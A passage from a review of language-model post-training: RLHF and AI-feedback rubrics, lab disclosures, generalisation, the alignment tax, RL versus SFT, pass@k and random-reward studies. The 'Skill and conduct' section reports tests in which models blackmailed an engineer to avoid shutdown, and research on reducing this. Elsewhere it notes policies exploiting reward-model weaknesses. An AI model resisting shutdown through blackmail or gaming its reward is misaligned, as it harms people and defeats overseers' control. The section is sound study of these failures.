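| MAI-Thinking-1 | Answer checks, code tests and model judges | A reward model trained on human preferences, model judges and rule checks |

Human comparisons have their clearest role in MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft trained its reward model only on preference data from human annotators hired through several vendors. The reward model takes several answers together and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each. The reward for an answer is the probability the model assigns to a score of 5.

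Microsoft found that this reward model was unreliable on safety. In an audit, it still gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the answers that broke the company's safety policy. Microsoft therefore gives the lowest possible reward to any answer that a safety judge rejects. The rubrics used by the model judges tended to make answers longer and more heavily styled, and Microsoft countered this with the human-trained reward model and automatic length limits.

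NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat teacher with several rounds of what it calls RLHF, but the reward came from a model judge that reasons about two answers before scoring them. NVIDIA built this judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra because increasingly capable policies were exploiting weaknesses in smaller reward models. It trained the judge to predict scores and rankings that seem to come at least partly from people, so human judgement is one step further from the policy than it was in InstructGPT.

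DeepSeek moved furthest from the original method. It gave up conventional reward models for V4 because they require extensive human annotation. Instead, the model that writes the answers also judges them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities together. DeepSeek reports robust scoring and better performance with only a "minimal" set of human annotations, but its description of the method gives no figures to support this. A model that has learned something false could state it in an answer and then approve that answer. A rubric that states the correct fact could help the model catch the error, so accurate judging depends heavily on who writes the rubrics and what they know.

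People also contributed to GLM-5 in an older way, by writing answers. Zhipu found that training only on model-written text led to wordy, formulaic answers, so it added responses written by human experts as examples of style and quality.

### Judging by written principles

AI feedback means preference judgements made by a model in place of a person. The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. Its constitution is a list of short written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and is then trained on the rewritten versions with SFT. Next, a model reads pairs of answers along with a principle and picks the better answer in each pair. These choices are used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds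 as in RLHF. Anthropic used AI judgements in place of human ones for harmlessness but kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

Current rubrics are often written for a single prompt. For instruction-following, Microsoft's judge marks each small requirement as met or unmet, and the system averages several passes. Developers can give NVIDIA's judge new principles at any time, which lets them correct a weakness without retraining the judge. AI feedback is appealing in large part because it is fast. Microsoft points out that it can change a model's behaviour without waiting for new human data and a retrained reward model.

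People still decide what the principles contain. Microsoft's style guide specifies a professional tone by default, few emojis and no sycophantic introductions. People also choose the prompts and the judge, which may itself have been trained on human preferences.

People also choose how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake. To train honesty, Microsoft gives the highest reward to confident correct answers, the steepest penalty to confident wrong ones, and a neutral reward to declining to answer. Suppose a confident correct answer scores 1 point, a confident wrong one loses c points, and declining scores 0. On average, answering then scores higher than declining only if the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with c = 4 it is 80%. These values are illustrative, but the people who set the real ones influence how confident a model should be before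 it tells someone that two medicines are safe together.

People can write down a useful part of what makes an answer good in a rubric. Using rubrics also moves decisions from a large group of raters to the few people who write or approve the text. Outsiders can criticise a published principle more easily than thousands of separate choices. But a judge that follows a rubric closely may miss a fault the rubric doesn't mention, which a rater might notice.

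### What the laboratories disclose

Some leading companies describe their feedback too broadly to show who or what judges the outputs. OpenAI says that its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra extended from the mix of pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". That grading could come from human raters, a model or an automatic test. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a single set of disclosures about types and quantities of data for that model and all later releases in its lifecycle, so it cannot show whether the use of human feedback changed between those releases.

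Anthropic says the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The private datasets could include human comparisons, but the description is too broad to confirm this. The system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers, which suggests that Anthropic still pays outside people for some of the work. That alone doesn't show how much their judgements affect the reward.

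Even a detailed technical report can leave it unclear where human feedback came in. DeepSeek published the formula for merging V4's teachers, but NVIDIA's model card for V4 lists the labelling of its training data as "Undisclosed". Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, reported how many contractors they hired, how they screened them and what they told them to value. Without such details, outsiders cannot tell whether a medical answer scored well because a doctor approved it, a layperson liked it or another model found that it met a rubric.

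### Does the name still fit?

MAI-Thinking-1 is still trained with RLHF in the strict sense, using a reward model that learned from people, and the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat teacher is close enough that the name is reasonable. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* training guide lists RLHF, RLVR and distillation as parts of the pipeline. "Reinforcement learning from AI feedback" better describes how MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek V4 learned open-ended tasks. RLHF is out of date as a name for post-training as a whole for all five models.

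Human preferences are also used outside the reward. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* calls them a direct signal of whether better benchmark scores lead to better experiences for users. Lambert thinks human preferences "haven't gone away" but are developing more slowly and getting less attention than the rest of post-training.

Training for open-ended tasks still follows the basic arrangement from 2022, although the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" now describes it less well. A learned judge scores the answers and training raises the scores, so a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes whether the judge learned from people or follows a rubric. Faults that come from the raters, such as a preference for confident or flattering answers, are harder to trace in current models. They can pass from people to a judge, then to a specialist model, and then to the finished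 model, even if no person ever compared two of the finished model's answers.

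## Does the training carry over to tasks that the feedback did not cover?

Developers can train a model on only a small sample of the requests it will later receive. Researchers have found that training on preferences often helps with requests outside that sample, but can make a model worse at tasks the feedback did not cover.

### Instruction tuning on public tasks

Models can learn to generalise across tasks without human preference data. In instruction tuning, researchers take existing datasets for many language tasks, such as translating sentences, sorting reviews into good and bad, and answering questions about a passage. They add a written instruction before each example, train a model on the mixture with SFT, and test it on kinds of task they left out. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, are well-known collections of this sort. According to Ouyang and colleagues, studies consistently show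 that this training improves performance on the omitted tasks, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Only generalisation beyond what instruction tuning achieves can therefore be attributed to RLHF.

OpenAI fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and, separately, on about a million from T0. Labellers then compared the two resulting models and InstructGPT with a baseline on requests from OpenAI's customers. The baseline was a GPT-3 of the same size that had gone through supervised fine-tuning on contractors' example answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73.4% of the time, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time, to the T0 model 79%, to plain GPT-3 85%, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt 71%.

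These figures reflect the effect of RLHF combined with that of the different prompts the models learned from. The shared opponent learned purely by imitation, as the FLAN and T0 models did, but from about 13,000 prompts that customers and contractors had written. It beat both of them at least 70% of the time, so the choice of prompts clearly mattered a great deal. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against this opponent is a better measure of what training on preferences added, although InstructGPT had also seen more prompts by then.

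The test also suited InstructGPT. Public datasets tend to cover tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training, but they used the same service for similar purposes. The results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 instead of InstructGPT, or when the judges were people who had produced none of the training data. Both checks are reassuring, but neither tested the model on tasks very different from those in its training.

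Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study the same limited case in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts would roughly halve it. The proof assumes that the true reward is known and is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and that the training prompts come to cover those features as n grows. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so it offers no guarantee for a new kind of task.

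### Tasks the labellers rarely saw

Stronger evidence that the training carries over to other tasks comes from requests that were rare in InstructGPT's training data, more than 96% of which was in English. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3.

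These examples are hand-picked too, and Ouyang and colleagues did not count how often the behaviour occurred. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do the same tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully, so InstructGPT had presumably not learned French or programming from the feedback. It had learned to treat text as an instruction, and that carried over to these tasks.

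Some habits did not carry over, and one, hedging, carried over too widely. InstructGPT tended to accept false premises, as it did with the question about eating socks. The researchers suspected this was because few training prompts contained false premises. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers suspected that the labellers, who had instructions to reward humility about uncertain matters, had taught the model to hedge in general. Similar hedging in answer to a question about a suspected overdose could delay treatment.

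The evidence on truthfulness is more encouraging. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the input, InstructGPT invented details 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

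### The alignment tax

Training on preferences also made the model worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered scores on several public tests:

- SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages
- DROP, which asks questions that require counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene
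- a standard test of translation from French to English

Such a loss is called an alignment tax. The researchers worried that a high tax would encourage developers to use models without this training, since those models would be better at the affected tasks.

Their remedy was to keep some pre-training going during reinforcement learning. They called this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one known as InstructGPT. Training tries to maximise

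average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ × average of log π(t)

The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective, with the model after SFT as π_ref. In the last term, t is a passage of pre-training text, and log π(t) is the sum of the log probabilities that the policy gives to the passage's tokens. Maximising this term alone would be ordinary pre-training. The weight γ sets how much the term counts, and γ = 0 gives plain PPO. If reinforcement learning halves the probability of one token in the passage, log π(t) falls by 0.69 and the objective falls by 0.69 × γ. Training therefore favours increases in reward that leave the policy's predictions of ordinary text mostly intact.

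PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on every dataset, and the model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It had little effect on how often labellers preferred the model's answers. The model still scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. The researchers also tried raising β to keep the policy closer to its starting point, but this greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Measuring the KL divergence from the original GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results.

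A likely reason is that the KL penalty restrains only the policy's answers to the training prompts. It has no direct effect on how the model reads a passage from DROP, whichever model the penalty uses for comparison. Pre-training text covers a much wider range of material. Adding it can protect a skill only if the added text exercises that skill, and developers will notice a loss only if they test for it.

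### Moving the test away from the training data

InstructGPT's results don't show whether training on preferences holds up better than imitation as requests become less familiar. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by comparing SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 selection on 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA.

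For summarisation, they trained models on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and on the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They tested the models on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction-following, they took existing models from the AlpacaFarm project and tested them on three sets of instructions. One set came from the same process as the training data. Another, AlpacaEval, drew on several public collections. They made the hardest set themselves from requests with several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

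RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or not. This does not by itself show that RLHF generalises better, since a model with a higher win rate on familiar tasks can drop further and still score higher on unfamiliar ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore also measured how far each model's win rate fell between the familiar and unfamiliar sets. The drop was about the same for each method from Reddit to news, and again from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval, but on the multi-step instructions it was much smaller for RLHF than for SFT. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate over SFT rose by about 3.5% from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval. The researchers call their results mixed and conclude that RLHF's advantage in generalisation is clearest when the change is large.

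The reward model still worked well on news summaries. It predicted people's choices 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for Reddit summaries, and people also agree with each other less about news summaries. Best-of-16's performance still dropped as much as SFT's, because the SFT model that wrote the candidates produced fewer good summaries for the reward model to pick out.

A small check against human judges makes the summarisation result less certain. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's summary only 8% of the time. Human raters preferred each model's summaries to the reference 30% of the time. The gap in GPT-4's ratings is only four summaries, so the human figures don't refute the main result. But they do show that an advantage measured with a model judge may not be visible to people.

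In further experiments with models of 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, Kirk and colleagues trained on only part of the Reddit data, such as the shorter posts or those from a forum about relationships, and tested on the rest. Best-of-N generalised best, followed by RLHF and then SFT. They scored the outputs with a reward model, which may have favoured the two methods that use one.

Kirk and colleagues discuss two possible explanations for RLHF's advantage but did not test either. One is that the model practises on its own text in RLHF but not in SFT. The other is that SFT may train a model to state things its own knowledge does not support, which could teach it to make things up. However, RLHF's summaries were much less varied than those from SFT.

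### Separating the prompts from the reward

Kirk and colleagues compared methods on broadly similar kinds of tasks. Developers now train models on a wider range, using automatic checks to score mathematics and learned reward models to score conversation, and they hope that training on each will improve performance on the other. Comparing a typical RLVR model with a typical RLHF model cannot show whether it does, because the two differ in both their prompts and their rewards.

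Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained each version from Qwen3-4B-Base, Alibaba's base model with 4 billion parameters, using PPO on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions on many subjects collected from the web, or open-ended chat. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model that was never given a known answer. Chat prompts have no known answers, so only the reward model could score responses to them.

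The results below are percentages. MATH500 has 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For AlpacaEval, a model judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score corrects for length. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses harder prompts.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
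| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved performance in mathematics almost exactly as much as training on mathematics did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The two scores on MATH500, 79.2% and 79.8%, differ by three problems out of 500. Tidier formatting does not explain the gain, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. Training with the maths verifier still did better on AIME, a harder competition, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% for chat training and 7.7% for the base model.

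Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, but some of that gain probably came from the model learning to answer and then stop. On Arena-Hard, the base model hit the length limit in about a quarter of its responses, compared with about 3% for the maths-trained model. More verifiable data did not close the remaining gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

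The scores of 61.2 and 29.9 come from training that differed in both prompts and reward. With maths prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points. The other 26.9 came from keeping the reward model and replacing the maths prompts with chat. But the same change of reward added 12.7 points on the web questions, so its effect depends on the prompts. A reward model adds more when responses can differ in ways other than the final answer.

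The order of training also mattered. When Yin and colleagues trained on maths with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model, MATH500 rose to 83.2 and Arena-Hard to 80.3, but AlpacaEval reached only 48.8. In the reverse order, the maths stage lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2. The amount of chat data mainly affected conversation scores. With 1,000 chat prompts, MATH500 was already 76.4, while AlpacaEval was 34.8. The runs with more prompts also trained for longer, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of data and computation.

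The main pattern also appeared in a model with 8 billion parameters. Chat training raised its MATH500 score from 68.4 to 81.0, close to the 82.4 it reached when trained with the maths verifier. Its AlpacaEval score was 63.6 after chat training and 35.6 after training with the verifier. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, gained much less in mathematics. Its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 47.2 with chat training and to 46.8 with the verifier. The comparison is loose because this model is smaller and from another family, but it suggests that reinforcement learning brings out a good part of these skills only once, when a base model first learns to respond as an assistant.

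Several features of the experiment limit how far the findings apply to large commercial models:

- **Size and setting.** The models had at most 8 billion parameters, wrote fairly short answers and did not use tools or extended reasoning.
- **Model judges.** No person rated the conversations. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a second judge, ranked the versions in the same order but gave the chat-trained model 21.9 on AlpacaEval instead of 61.2, and the maths-trained model 8.9 instead of 29.9.
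- **No KL penalty.** Only the clip in PPO and the short run kept the policies near their starting point, unlike in InstructGPT.
- **A ready-made reward model.** The researchers used an existing model and collected no preferences of their own. If its preference data included mathematics and code, it may have learned to favour careful reasoning in any answer. The feedback behind it would then have covered more than the 5,000 prompts did.

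Yin and colleagues also trained most versions only once. When they trained one of them again, the scores differed by up to 2.1 points on most tests and by 4.0 on a set of graduate-level science questions, so small differences in the table mean little. Their results are good evidence that reasoning skills can carry over from open-ended conversation to mathematics and code. They did not test medical or legal advice, where a model needs specialist facts as well as sound reasoning.

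### Skill and conduct

A model can carry skills such as mathematics and programming over to new tasks without also carrying over good conduct. InstructGPT is an early example. When Ouyang and colleagues told it to be respectful, it produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it did no better than GPT-3, and when they asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did. The labellers had put helpfulness first during training, and the model had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

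Anthropic found a related problem in models that act on their own. In 2025 it published tests that placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause in Claude 4, the family of models that Anthropic was training at the time. Nearly all of its training in good conduct had used ordinary RLHF data from chats, with no examples of tool use. This had been enough when people used models mostly for conversation. The researchers concluded that this gap in the training was largely responsible, and that Claude had reverted to what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

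The researchers tried the obvious remedy, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced dilemmas much like those in the tests and did not take the harmful option. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The results were even worse when they chose the transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. The researchers believe that this model's scores were a poor measure of proper behaviour in such situations. If so, the learned reward, as well as the policy, had failed to carry over to them.

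Transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. A different dataset had the same effect with 1/28 as much text. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice but doesn't have to act itself. The effect depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

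The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour than models trained on near-copies of the tests. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such near-copies. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A good score on a test that resembles the training is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. The same caution applies to a model trained on its developer's own set of mental-health conversations.

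Most of these experiments used SFT or further training on documents, so they don't isolate what human preferences contribute. Kutasov and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, to train a model to handle harmful requests in ordinary chats. In some versions they added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions, though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas still improved slightly but significantly faster in these versions. This suggests that varied settings help good conduct carry over to new situations, but the experiment did not compare human feedback with other sources of reward.

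How trained behaviour carries over to new tasks also depends on what a model learned before the feedback began. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pre-trained models, trained them on documents about their intended values, and then fine-tuned them identically. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values. Training on such documents also substantially reduced the kind of misbehaviour that Anthropic's dilemmas had exposed.

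## Does the generality come from reinforcement learning or from what came before it?

Yin and colleagues found that training on chat improved a base model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. One explanation is that pre-training had already supplied the skill and post-training mostly brings it out. Another is that reinforcement learning teaches behaviour that imitation does not, because it trains the model on its own attempts, both failed and successful. If pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's skill, feedback can do little in fields that the pre-training text barely covered.

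### What a thousand examples can do

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and skills in pre-training, and that post-training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any reinforcement learning. On 300 prompts, crowd workers rated its answers equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The model could also hold a conversation, although the 1,000 examples included no dialogues.

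These ratings measure preference, so they show that a thousand examples can teach a strong base model to respond like a good assistant, but not that its answers are correct. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared the LIMA examples with 1,000 examples from a single task, either school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. The task-specific examples led to far better performance on that task, so post-training can teach more than style. Still, a thousand examples can hardly teach arithmetic from scratch, so they probably drew on skills from pre-training too.

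### One attempt or many

Another way to find out what a base model can already do is to give it many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves one on 30% of its attempts and the other on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one on 90% of its attempts and never solves the harder one.

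| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as likely to be correct on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it by the seventh. In practice nobody knows p, the chance that a single answer is correct, so researchers estimate pass@k by collecting a batch of answers and calculating how often k of them, picked at random, would include a correct one. If 2 answers out of 10 are correct, 64 of the 120 ways to pick three include a correct answer, so pass@3 is 53%.

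In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with RLVR did better at k = 1, but their base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

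They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, which fits the formula that reweights existing answers. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning stayed clearly ahead of its base model as k grew.

Other results are less clear-cut. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept their lead over their base models as k rose, but the test stopped at k = 16, probably too early to see a reversal. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, allowed 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems and found that both SFT and reinforcement learning made some problems newly solvable and put others out of reach. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training could let a model surpass its base, so their results describe the training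 runs of early 2025 and don't establish a fixed limit.

Pass@k is also a poor measure of how useful a model is to someone who cannot check its answers. A patient who asks about a drug interaction gets one answer, and would not know which of 128 to trust. A better chance of a correct first answer helps that patient, even if the base model could have produced the same answer eventually.

### Random rewards

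Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come largely from what the model could already do. The same training often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

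Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues suggest that it is the clipping in GRPO, which can strengthen behaviors the model already has. Qwen already tended to write its reasoning as code, and the share of answers written this way rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

Another possibility is that Qwen had seen the test during pre-training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, cites an experiment in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed 3.8%. On a test that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that Qwen's initial score was probably too low because the prompt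 format did not suit a base model, which would make later gains look larger.

Neither coding habits nor leaked tests explain every case in which uninformative rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that these rewards also helped a Llama model that almost never reasoned in code, on two kinds of reasoning task. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that such rewards can help even when the model has not seen the test.

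In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model becomes able to benefit from reinforcement learning. They applied it to versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in training, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Early in pre-training, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards improved performance, but random ones still had little effect. Random rewards produced large gains only after the model had entered mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller, curated mix of high-quality and task-focused text, and then only in some runs. Two of the saved versions solved 3.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

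The researchers also trained two versions on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of pre-training and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training. When the later version had written the answers, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version. Since both learned from the same material, the difference must come from the models. The best single run in this experiment reached 80%, but identifying it required an answer key, so the averages are a fairer guide.

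Some of the apparent generality may also come from how programs score the tests. Many scoring programs look for the answer in a box, where mathematics training teaches models to put it. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, re-scored the outputs of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version of it trained with RLVR, using a program that also accepted answers in ordinary prose. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain from training fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so about 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. For a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, format explained almost none of the gain.

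### The case that reinforcement learning generalises better

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model, which reads both text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, it had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards, with the jack, queen and king all counting as 10. In a navigation task, it followed instructions through real streets using compass directions such as "north". After an initial round of SFT, one copy of the model was trained with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, both using the same amount of computation.

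The researchers then changed the rules so that face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the model had to navigate with "left" and "right". The figures below are the percentages of card games solved and of navigation steps taken correctly under the new rules.

| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
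| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

In every case, reinforcement learning helped and further SFT hurt. Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF held up better than SFT on unfamiliar multi-step instructions. But most of the gap between the two methods in the table comes from the harm done by extra SFT. On the card game, reinforcement learning added only 3 to 3.5 points.

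The model could also revise its answer after feedback from a verifier. In a separate comparison on the card game, reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten. Reinforcement learning worked only after SFT. Without it, the base model rambled so much that the verifier could not score its answers, and every run failed.

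### Does imitation have to memorise?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute SFT's failure to generalize largely to training prompts that never varied. They used the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In one test, the prompt told the models to use new commands, but the program still accepted only the old ones. The models did about as well as they had under the original rules, which suggests that they had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that had never changed in training.

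When the researchers varied the command names and card values during supervised fine-tuning, the models handled new ones well. Adding worked reasoning to the examples also helped with harder puzzles, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the worked reasoning came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on these tasks.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of skills by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and evaluating it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct solution per problem did less well. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When the SFT data also included eight attempts per problem, some of them wrong, SFT did about as well. SFT outperformed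 reinforcement learning when 90% of its data came from a model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model.

Models trained on the larger datasets, which covered more of the rarer solution methods, used those methods more often on other tasks. The researchers also proved, for a highly simplified model, that SFT generalises only to methods its data cover well, while reinforcement learning also generalises to methods those data barely cover.

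Some of the test scores may reflect format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, several of the SFT models scored around 1%, far worse than guessing. The scoring program probably failed to find their answers.

Even so, the two replies make it hard to argue that imitation can only memorise. They don't make reinforcement learning redundant, since both relied on solutions from a model trained with it. Reinforcement learning may matter most as a way to generate varied solutions that suit the model, which SFT can then teach as well.

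### How SFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning

The model that SFT produces limits what later reinforcement learning can find, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. With right-or-wrong rewards and G answers, each right with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Suppose two models each average 50% on a set of problems. One always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so it learns nothing. The other solves every problem half the time, and more than 99% of its groups of eight attempts at a problem contain both right and wrong answers.

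Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, found that varied SFT examples can help a model generalize after reinforcement learning. From one pool of correct puzzle solutions, they chose two sets of equal size, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. They trained a copy of OLMo 3 7B on each set and then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning. On kinds of puzzle absent from the SFT data, the copy trained on varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8. Across all the puzzles, it solved 1,133 that the other copy missed and missed 53 that the other copy solved.

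The researchers ran this comparison only once, and their evidence for the cause is weaker. In a separate test on 64 mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, training on varied solutions led to both right and wrong answers on 35 problems, while training on similar solutions did so on 30.

Too much SFT can also make later reinforcement learning less effective. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared a model after 2 passes through its SFT data with the same model after 32. The 32-pass version scored slightly higher on MATH-500, 15.8% against 15.2%, but it put so much probability on its top choice of next token that it rarely sampled alternatives. It then gained much less from reinforcement learning, so choosing between the two by SFT score would have meant picking the worse starting point.

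### What carries over to human feedback

LIMA's comparison used human preferences, but most of the other evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF should also depend on the starting model, because it too trains a policy on its own answers and cannot reward an answer the policy never produces. The KL penalty normally used in RLHF may narrow the range of problems a model can solve. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty to RLVR, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. This was a single experiment without a reward model trained on human judgements.

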